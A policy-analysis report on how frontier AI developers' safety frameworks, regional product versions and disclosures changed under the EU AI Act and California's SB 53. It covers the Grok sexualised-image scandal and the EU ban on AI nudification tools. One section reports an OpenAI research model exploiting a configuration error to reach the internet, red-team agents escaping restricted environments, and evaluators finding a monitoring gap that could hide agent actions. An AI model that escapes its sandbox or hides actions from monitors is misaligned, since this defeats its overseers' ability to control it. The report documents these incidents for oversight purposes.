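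Axios pointed out that the institute's panel included several prominent critics of the industry, and the panel's wording reflects that. The changes in OpenAI's and Anthropic's treatment of competitors are easier to check than the panel's grades, because the companies publish their frameworks. Those documents do not show that Anthropic's change caused the others. Williams and Freund had worried that rivals would use Anthropic's change as an excuse, but companies under the same competitive pressure could also have reached similar conclusions independently.

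If each company may relax its safety practices when a rival does less, one lenient developer can lower the standard for all of them. The EU's Code of Practice partly prevents this, because signatories must keep to their written risk limits or justify any change to the AI Office, whatever their competitors do.

### Restraint in 2026

Despite the weaker pledges, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet in September 2026. No regulator is known to have ordered the suspension. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

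During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

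OpenAI said it paused training for security reasons, and it restarted once it believed it had closed the escape routes, which is consistent with that explanation. If it had paused because it thought its models were becoming too capable, repairing the network would not have been enough for it to restart.

Several other motives would have led to the same decision. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered a loss might sue. Another escape could have strengthened the case for new laws or frightened investors, a particular concern for any company planning to go public. Staff may also have thought it wrong to continue. The 11-day pause does not show which motive was behind it, because it was a minor disruption compared with any of the dangers it might have averted.

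A costly decision is better evidence of conviction. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contract rather than drop its limits on military use. But it has also changed its limits in line with demand. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, and between 2024 and 2026 all four reversed those bans and sought defence work.

The companies have given up little so far by calling for a wider slowdown. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in February 2026 that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, every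 such proposal required well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

These conditions may be sincere, since a company that believes pausing alone would only help its rivals should ask for a joint pause. But a company with no intention of slowing down could make the same offer, confident that the United States and China would not soon agree. A binding rule could remove this excuse by applying to all competitors. The AI Act does so only in part, because each developer sets its own limits on risk.

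## Do developers build one model for the world or one for each region?

Developers mostly train one model for the whole world and vary the product built on it by region. Training and testing a second model costs more than adding a filter that checks the user's location. An EU rule about training is therefore more likely to affect users in Texas than an EU rule about what a chatbot may display. The public evidence fits this pattern, but it consists mostly of launch dates, company announcements and one scandal over sexualised images.

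### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to turn its standards into global ones. Companies may apply an EU rule everywhere because that is easier than running separate versions (the de facto effect), or other governments may copy the rule (the de jure effect). Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, gives the GDPR as an example of both. Apple and Google adopted its standards for their whole market, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

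Bradford expects companies to apply an EU rule worldwide when five conditions hold: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, a market that companies cannot escape by moving, and a product that is costly to split into regional versions. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied these conditions to the draft AI Act before lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models. It predicted that large American companies would follow parts of the Act worldwide, especially its rules on risk management, record-keeping, transparency and cybersecurity for high-risk systems.

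Frontier models clearly meet the condition on market size, because the EU has about 450 million inhabitants and the leading American developers sell there as well as in other markets. These developers have a reason to build a version that complies with EU rules, and then to consider selling it elsewhere.

The regulator's capacity is less certain. Siegmann and Anderljung rated the EU's capacity highly, but the AI Office needs skilled staff to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Political pressure also matters. By August 2025, according to Crum, complaints from Washington and European companies had led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. Lawmakers eventually left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. A company that expects weak enforcement has less reason to change its practices, in Europe or elsewhere.

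A rule can change a company's conduct abroad only if it is stricter than what the company would do there anyway. The EU regime is broader than any US state law, but it lets developers decide most of what their models refuse to do. Crum finds the Act as a whole "very procedural". Procedures can spread without changing a model's behaviour. If a developer sells the same weights in the EU and Texas, its tests for the EU also cover the model it sells in Texas, but that model may answer as it did before.

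A developer can avoid the AI Act only by giving up its EU sales. A bank can avoid an EU rule by moving its trading desk from Frankfurt to New York, but a chatbot company that relocates still has customers in the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung add that leaving the EU market would become more attractive if compliance made a product so expensive or limited that many Europeans stopped buying it.

The cost of splitting a product by region depends most on which safeguard differs. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for a change made so early in development that the company must maintain two technical systems. Removing material from the pre-training data is an early fork, while blocking certain answers after the model has produced them splits the product only at the last step.

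Crum doubts that the AI Act will spread as the GDPR did, because privacy regulators could build on long experience, whereas nobody yet knows which AI rules work. He expects governments to try different approaches, watch one another's results and copy selectively, with the EU as one participant among several. He also cites the legal scholars Almada and Radu, who argue that the Act's spread could do harm because it relies on product-safety law, which is poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights. These arguments mainly concern what other governments will do, while a company that sells one product in many markets faces a narrower financial choice.

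### When one version is cheaper than two

A company that has decided to sell in the EU must pay to build a version that complies there, whatever it sells elsewhere. Its choice for other markets therefore depends on two other costs. The first is the extra cost of keeping a second version for those markets. The second is what using the EU version there would cost the company, mainly through lost sales, minus any gains, such as greater trust from customers. The company should use the EU version everywhere if the first cost is greater than the second.

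The figures in this example are invented. A developer earns $20 billion a year outside the EU, and for simplicity, each dollar of lost sales reduces profit by a dollar.

| | Retraining a model | Regional filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU rule | Leave certain data out of pre-training | Block certain answers |
| Cost of a second version (D) | $400 million for another training run, tests and upkeep | $3 million for location checks and a second setting |
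| Cost of the strict version elsewhere (L) | 0.5% of sales, or $100 million | 0.2% of sales, or $40 million |
| Cheaper choice | One model for the world | A stricter filter in the EU only |
| Saving | $300 million | $37 million |

Training a second model pays off only if using the strict one everywhere would cost the developer more than 2% of its sales outside the EU, while building a second filter pays off once that loss exceeds 0.015%. Developers therefore tend to use the same weights worldwide but vary their filters by region, even when the EU rules for both are equally strict.

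A middle option is to fine-tune one base model into two regional versions. This costs far less than two pre-training runs but still doubles much of the testing. Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in 2024, so a company can run two models if it has enough reason to, and it could divide users by country in the same way.

A company may also apply a filter worldwide if doing so costs little. Suppose the blocked answers are so unpopular or legally dangerous that losing them outside the EU costs only $1 million. Keeping a second setting would then cost $3 million to save $1 million. In practice, the company also has to consider users who make their traffic appear to come from another country with a virtual private network (VPN).

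Before choosing between one version and two, the company must decide whether and when to enter the EU. If it expects $4 billion a year in profit there, few compliance costs would justify leaving. Delaying a single feature costs much less. If a voice feature would earn $5 million a month in the EU, a two-month delay costs $10 million, which may be worth it for a careful legal review. The rule therefore predicts many late launches and few complete withdrawals.

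### Companies that cite the AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed the public documents and survey answers of 2,973 companies and reported signs of a Brussels effect. Hajdari writes in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47% of the companies that cited the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. Information technology firms made up nearly 40% of this group.

Only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those frameworks mentioned the Act. These percentages imply that about 205 companies cited the Act and that about 96 of those, or 3% of the whole sample, were based outside the EU. About 34 of the 96 (35%) were American, and only a few companies anywhere train frontier models.

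Citations of the Act by companies based outside the EU are also weak evidence of a Brussels effect. The Act binds any of these companies whose AI systems people use in the EU, although Hajdari's article describes them as having no legal obligation to follow it. A software company in Chicago may cite the Act because it has customers in Frankfurt. The Brussels effect concerns what that company does for its customers in Chicago, which the analysis did not measure.

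Companies that cite a law may not follow it. Only 12.4% of the companies worldwide had a policy that required a person to review individual AI decisions, and Thomson Reuters reports from the same project that 72% did not assess AI's impact. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that, before the Commission could impose fines, some large frontier developers published only a paragraph or two about their training data, far less than the Act required.

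The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* presents the analysis as welcome evidence of a global effect. But it also notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services. Developers have done the same with several AI products.

### Products that reached Europe late

Google released Bard, its first rival to ChatGPT, in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in about 180 countries and territories that May, but not in the EU. In June it postponed the EU launch after the Irish data-protection authority said Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard there in July with clearer notices and more control for users over their data, but announced no separate model for Europe. It also agreed to report back to the authority after three months.

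Meta went further in July 2024, when it told Axios that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its main complaint was about how the GDPR applied to training on Europeans' posts, which the Irish authority had persuaded it to pause a month earlier. The licence for the Llama 3.2 vision models, released that September, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. Llama 4 had the same restriction in 2025.

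Meta had one set of weights and a licence that varied by region. Restricting use in the EU did not make the model safer, and since anyone could copy the published weights, it could not reliably keep them out of the EU. Meta allowed use in Britain, whose data-protection law is very similar to the EU's. That suggests the company was reacting to how it expected EU authorities to apply the law, and perhaps also putting pressure on them.

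In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology platforms to open some functions to rivals. Apple argued that opening them could endanger users' privacy and security. The features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones about five months later. Apple did not say that it had trained its models differently for Europe.

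OpenAI has launched several products later in the EU than elsewhere. It released ChatGPT's advanced voice mode to paying users in September 2024, but those in the EU got it about a month later. It launched Sora, its video generator, in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU and Britain at the end of February 2025. OpenAI gave no detailed public reason for either delay. The voice delay also affected Britain and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had not yet taken effect.

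In these cases the release date changed, and so did some of Bard's privacy controls, but no company is known to have built a safer model for Europe. A delay can still affect safety. Europeans may receive a feature after users elsewhere have exposed its worst faults, or they may wait longer for a model that handles a mental health crisis better than the old one. No study appears to have measured either effect.

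The United States can also impose regional limits. Its export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 were more drastic than any of these delays.

### The Grok images

Grok, the chatbot made by xAI (now called SpaceXAI), runs inside the social network X and as a separate app and website. According to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, the company added a button just before Christmas 2025 that let users edit any image on X. Some used it to undress people in photographs without their consent.

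According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, the surge in sexualised images began on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and included at least 1.8 million images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, including 23,000 that seemed to show children, according to Ta Nea's *Στο στόχαστρο της Κομισιόν η πλατφόρμα Χ του Ιλον Μασκ* (2026).

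X first restricted the feature on 8 January by limiting it to paying subscribers. Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, had already asked the company for an explanation by then, and it opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing.

The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* reported that this block applied to the public Grok account on X and to all users worldwide. But X said it would block the creation of new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where such images were illegal.

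| Function | Where the company restricted it |
| --- | --- |
| Editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, through the Grok account on X | Worldwide |
| Generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear | Places where this is illegal |
| Viewing, generating or sharing pornographic images in the standalone Grok service | UK internet addresses |
| Sexually explicit conversations with companion chatbots such as "Ani" | UK users |

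The last two restrictions followed further talks with Ofcom, the British regulator, which described them in October 2026. The UK's Online Safety Act did not fully cover the standalone chatbot, so Ofcom could not investigate how it created illegal images, but the regulator still negotiated changes. In January the company had also blocked the standalone chatbot from making or showing images of real people in revealing clothing, and Ofcom mentioned no geographic limit on that restriction.

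The pattern fits the decision rule fairly well. A tool for undressing strangers brings legal and reputational trouble almost everywhere, so a company gains little by offering it in only some countries. Pornography that involves no real person is legal for adults in many places and attracts paying customers, so the company has a reason to block it only where a regulator objects. X described the changes as "technological measures" and did not say that it had retrained the model. The first fixes came quickly, which suggests that X added a filter or changed settings.

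X's worldwide block is a doubtful example of a Brussels effect. Ta Nea credits pressure from European regulators, while Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* cites Ofcom and the general outcry. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) notes that Malaysia and Indonesia had also acted. The European Commission opened its formal case only on 26 January, 12 days after X announced the block.

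That case relies on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services, and to report on a new function before launch if it could greatly change those risks. The Commission is investigating whether X met these requirements for Grok. An official said X's January measures had not removed the Commission's wider concerns.

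*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X had written three annual risk reports under the DSA, none of which assessed Grok. In one of them, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it was part of X's service or a related system. She also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If she is right, X's failure in Europe began well before it had to choose between a global and a regional filter.

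Privacy authorities opened their own cases. iKNOW Politics mentions a GDPR investigation, led by Ireland's Data Protection Commission because X has its European headquarters in Dublin. Britain's Information Commissioner also began an investigation. The Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) reported that Ireland's online-safety regulator contacted the European Commission about Grok in early January. The regulator left the DSA case to the Commission.

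After the fixes, Reuters journalists found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told that those people had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. Some of the images on the website may predate the January changes, so they do not prove that the new blocks had failed.

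Clubic also reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, estimated in its stock-market listing documents that its legal risks from Grok exceed €460 million. A risk of that size gives the company a strong financial reason to prevent such images, whichever country's courts the risk comes from.

By early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor Ofcom had announced a final decision on Grok. Ofcom had finished gathering evidence by October and was deciding whether X had broken the law. Its investigation had already led X to close a gap that let unverified accounts see pornography. The Irish inquiry also appears unfinished.

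### The ban on non-consensual intimate images

The scandal led the EU to ban AI systems that undress people. The Commission's November 2025 draft of the Digital Omnibus did not include the ban. The Council and the European Parliament both added it in March 2026, and it has applied since 2 December.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) sets out what it covers. A company may not offer an AI system in the EU that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. It applies to the provider in two situations:

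- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- The system's design, training or functions make this outcome reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate technical measures to prevent it.

An organisation that merely uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system for this purpose.

Grok as it stood in December 2025 would probably have fallen under the second situation. It was built for more than undressing people, but a button for editing any photograph on a social network made that use easy to foresee, and users could repeat it at will. The dispute would have been about whether xAI's safeguards were adequate. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable measures.

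This comes much closer to requiring models to refuse than any of the Act's duties on general-purpose models, because it names a kind of output. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and that percentage is more than twice the one for breaching the duties on models. But the provider can still choose whether to remove sexual images from the training data, fine-tune the model to refuse, or check each picture before the user sees it. The first two methods would usually affect users in every country, while the last could be limited to the EU.

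Developers have little reason to build a separate regional version here. A developer would gain little legitimate business by letting Americans make fake nude images of strangers, and the US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish such images without consent. Leading developers such as OpenAI and Google already prohibited this use of their products before the EU acted.

No frontier developer appears to have announced a change specifically because of the ban. X introduced its main restrictions in January, almost 11 months before the ban applied, and the scandal over X's product helped cause the ban. The ban therefore cannot explain those restrictions, though it could still discourage X from relaxing them.

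The ban's first effects on smaller services were also limited. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act. These national gaps matter less for a chatbot built into a very large platform such as X, because the EU's AI Office has sole responsibility for it. An anonymous website with no office in Europe has less to lose than X, so a Brussels effect is unlikely there.

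The Commission also tried to reach such services through the companies that help people find them. On the first day, it asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep undressing apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks, The Brussels Times reported. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

### Testing the same model from different countries

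No published study appears to have compared one frontier model's refusals when the same set of dangerous requests is sent from several countries. The Reuters tests of Grok showed that its safeguards could fail, but they did not systematically compare countries.

Such a study would be fairly simple. Testers in Paris and Chicago could open identical accounts, choose the same model and send the same English requests at the same time. They would have to repeat each request, since a model can refuse once and comply the next time. They could then run the test again through the developer's programming interface, which gives other companies more direct access to the model. If the Paris app refused more often but the two cities got similar results through the interface, the difference would probably come from a filter or setting in the app.

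Detecting small differences would take many requests. Suppose a model refused 97% of dangerous requests in Paris and 95% in Chicago. Testers would need about 1,500 requests from each city for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need the developer's permission or an account policy that tolerates such testing, because a company that monitors misuse might close the accounts of people who repeatedly ask for malware.

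## Did developers' safety documents change when the rules arrived?

Some developers' safety documents changed, but by less than the number of new documents suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish separate frameworks for legal compliance, and they and Google DeepMind have added harmful manipulation to the risks they cover. But OpenAI's threshold for help with biological weapons is worded exactly as it was before the Code of Practice. Deadlines had a clearer effect on the summaries of training content that the AI Act requires. OpenAI and Google, among others, published theirs only in the months before the Commission could fine them.

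### Frameworks before and after the Code

Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice. The evaluator METR proposed them in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later.

| Date | Developers' documents | Rules and commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | |
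| December 2023 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, first version | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework | Seoul commitments |
| October 2024 | Anthropic: version 2 | |
| February 2025 | First frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon; draft from xAI; Google DeepMind: version 2 | Deadline for the Seoul commitments |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: version 2 | |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: version 2.2 | |
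| July 2025 | Meta: version 1.1 (14 July) | Code of Practice (10 July) |
| August 2025 | xAI: full framework (20 August) | AI Act duties on general-purpose models begin |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind: version 3 (22 September) | California passes SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework | |
| January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | |
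| May 2026 | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | |
| August 2026 | | Commission can fine providers |

All seven developers in the table had published a framework, or in xAI's case a draft, before the Code appeared. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI did so in February 2025 because the Seoul deadline fell that month. The Code therefore cannot explain why these companies have frameworks, although it may explain some of what they later put in them.

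Mistral also made the Seoul commitments, but in December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among six companies that had published no framework. Signing the Code did not require Mistral to publish one in full.

The EU may have influenced even the frameworks of early 2025. The Code went through several drafts from November 2024 onwards, and a developer could have adjusted its framework to an early draft months before the final text. Siméon Campos, founder of SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on managing AI risks, said in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that every Western frontier developer took part in the process.

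### Risks that developers added

Before the Code made four risks compulsory for signatories, developers chose their own lists.

| Developer | Risks covered before the Code | Risks covered afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself (April 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; loss of control (May 2026) |
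| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research (May 2025) | The same weapons; cyberattacks; sabotage by AI and loss of control; manipulation (compliance framework, by July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; deceptive models (February 2025) | The same risks, and manipulation (September 2025) |
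| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks (February 2025) | No new risks (July 2025) |

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a rule led a developer to add a risk to its list. Its first framework covered persuasion, but in April 2025 the company dropped that category and planned to handle persuasion through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour instead. Drafts of the Code already included harmful manipulation at the time. Thirteen months later, the risk returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to explain how it meets its legal obligations.

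The definitions in that document come partly from the rules. OpenAI's definition of loss of control follows the Code's and adds SB 53's list of conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. The document's thresholds for deaths and property damage also come from SB 53.

OpenAI's document still covers harmful manipulation in the least detail. It describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address influence operations better than testing beforehand. The measurable tiers that the Code requires may be in the unredacted framework that the AI Office receives.

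Google DeepMind added manipulation to the risks in its safety framework ten weeks after the Code appeared. It attributed the change to its own research on how models manipulate people, and its earlier framework had already dealt with models that deceive their overseers. But one passage suggests that its staff consulted the Code while drafting the new version. Google DeepMind explains that it reassesses a model because new capabilities may undermine the "justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The Code uses the same phrase, with "systemic" before "risks", in its rule on when a signatory must update its model report.

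Anthropic's list of risks grew in two steps. Its December 2025 announcement of its compliance framework listed weapons, cyber offence, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but not manipulation. By July 2026, Anthropic's description of the same framework included manipulation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so the EU's Code is the likelier reason for the addition, unless the framework already covered manipulation and the December announcement left it out.

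In July 2026, Anthropic's voluntary policy set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It set none for cyber offence or manipulation, which the company covered in the document it wrote for regulators. The law probably added less than this difference suggests, since a company that addresses cyberattacks in one document has little need to do so in another. Anthropic's voluntary policy had addressed cyberattacks in May 2025, before any law required it to.

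Meta, which declined to sign the Code, added no risks to its list. It published its July 2025 framework only four days after the Code, too soon to be a response, but was still using it in December. The contrast with the three signatories is less persuasive because other signatories did not change their lists. In December 2025, the public frameworks of xAI, Microsoft and Amazon did not cover manipulation, although all three had accepted the Code's safety chapter. Of the six large American signatories that publish frameworks, only Google DeepMind had added manipulation by then.

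### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published its framework 13 days before the law took effect. Anthropic said it would use the framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice.

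OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026, about nine weeks before the Commission could impose fines. It described its document as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements of various frontier AI laws". The document is both the framework SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework OpenAI gives the AI Office. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

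In these statements, the companies cite the law as the reason for the documents, but they do not credit it with most of the safety work the documents describe. Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance framework reflected practices it had followed for years. Writing them down again might matter because, Anthropic argued, such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" under SB 53 when models become more capable or competition grows.

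That protection applies to the framework a company publishes under SB 53. Two months after making this argument, Anthropic openly dropped the Responsible Scaling Policy's general pledge to pause. Because it had already designated that policy as voluntary, California would have struggled to treat the old pledge as binding. A company that keeps two documents can promise regulators the legal minimum and remain free to revise any more ambitious commitments.

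OpenAI's framework also assigns legal responsibility by region. A US company, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible for compliance in California. OpenAI Ireland is the official provider of the most capable models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". The AI Office therefore has a board within the EU that is responsible for this risk, but it is not clear from the framework whether that board could delay a model that the American parent wanted to release.

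### Thresholds, outside testers and incidents

OpenAI added a lower risk tier for biological and chemical weapons and gave all three tiers new labels, but it kept its two earlier thresholds. The second tier begins when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI used the same sentence for its "High" threshold in April 2025. The third tier repeats the old "Critical" threshold, which covers models that help experts create a dangerous new threat or that can complete the whole process alone.

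The loss-of-control tiers go further beyond the old framework, which covered only AI that improves itself. In the second tier, a model can reliably evade detection in many kinds of tests and hide its intentions from people monitoring its written reasoning. In the third, it can also gather resources and expand its capacity while people try to stop it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

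The Code's requirement for independent testing had less influence on the wording. OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which "may" include independent evaluators. It may have chosen the cautious verb because California can enforce such promises under SB 53. In its voluntary policy of May 2025, Anthropic said it "will" seek expert input and would pay a third party to check about once a year whether it had followed its main procedures.

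OpenAI describes an incident response plan that covers events reportable under SB 53 and other laws. Staff first decide how serious an event is, then contain it, investigate the cause and work out whether the company must tell a regulator. The public document does not include the legal deadlines or examples of what OpenAI would report. Campos observed in August 2025 that the industry did little incident reporting, so the laws may have required new procedures in this area.

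OpenAI also promises to consider every six months whether to update the model reports for its most capable models, and lists three exceptions. For one, it cites the relevant appendix of the Code by number. A company following only its own judgement would have had no reason to include that rule.

### Two comparisons of frameworks

METR looked for nine elements in twelve companies' frameworks and printed the relevant passages beside extracts from the Code and SB 53. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the December edition, found that:

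- all twelve included safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates;
- eleven covered the security of model weights;
- nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and nine explained when the company would run tests;
- eight gave conditions for halting development;
- seven promised to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests.

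These counts do not match up with whether a company signed the Code. Meta's framework had all nine elements, as did those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Amazon's lacked conditions for halting development. xAI's had only six, although xAI had accepted the Code's safety chapter and published its framework about three weeks after the Act's duties began. It lacked conditions for halting development, a promise to draw out full capabilities and a timetable for tests, all of which the Code requires. xAI may have given the AI Office more than it published.

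METR recorded whether an element was present, which is easier to establish than how demanding it was, so NVIDIA's reference to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" counts towards the same total as Meta's commitment to stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk. METR warned that the policies differ substantially. It also has a stake in such frameworks, because it proposed them and took part in drafting the Code. By late 2025 it was using the Code as the main source for its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template any developer can copy.

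The Future of Life Institute's sheets, including *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), compare companies' frameworks with individual measures in the Code. They place a paraphrase of each measure beside a description of what eight companies had published. Three of the eight, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, had no public framework.

The sheet on risk thresholds shows a weakness in the other five. The Code asks for measurable tiers, but Future of Life Institute researchers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly described their tiers in words. Anthropic and OpenAI did not explain how they chose their tiers, and Google DeepMind gave few details. A phrase such as "meaningful assistance to novices" lets the company decide which test results would count.

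xAI had chosen numbers. It aimed for its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. A model that lied 49% of the time would meet the second target. The institute noted that xAI had not linked either number to a specific threat or explained what safeguards would follow if the model missed it. Of the two kinds of threshold, xAI's are easier to check, but they may reveal less about danger.

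The sheets describe the frameworks but do not score them, assess compliance or explain how the researchers judged each passage. They also predate OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance documents. A developer could look worse in this comparison than it would to the AI Office, which sees the unredacted text.

### Transparency and training content

Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure openness more broadly in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about a model's data, computing power, capabilities and use. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025, four months after the AI Act's transparency duties began. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14.

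The researchers changed many indicators in 2025 and added companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so part of the fall reflects a harder test and a different sample. Even so, nothing in the index suggests that the Act quickly made developers more open to the public. Most of the documentation the Act requires goes to the AI Office or to companies that build on a model.

The summary of training content is an exception, because every provider has had to publish one for new models since August 2025. For older models, the European Commission lets providers leave out information they cannot recover, as long as they state and justify the gap.

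For months, several leading developers ignored the duty to publish a summary. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three signatories of the Code for releasing new models without one. In March 2026, the researchers writing for Tech Policy Press found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They graded five from other providers, and only the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. The summary for the Swiss open-source model Apertus received top marks throughout, so a team with far less money than OpenAI was able to complete the template.

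The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after fines became possible. They included summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. The law had required them for a year. The threat of a fine is the most obvious explanation for the late rush, although the AI Office had also been holding informal talks with providers.

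AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the summaries mostly C grades for transparency and C-minus to D for usefulness, based on its own reading of the Act. Most providers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without identifying the version. None listed the domains it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Google covered a family of models in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that showed differences between related models. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them almost by accident.

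The lab also found no summary for 20 models that it thought should have one. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The omission may be lawful if Sol is a modified version of Luna. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider for which the lab found a summary.

Most of this information is more useful to copyright owners than to people assessing a model's dangers, but the template also covers how a provider removed illegal content. xAI's summary for Grok, published seven months after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. xAI thus left out the safety issue on which it had faced the most criticism, though the omission does not prove that such material remained in the data.

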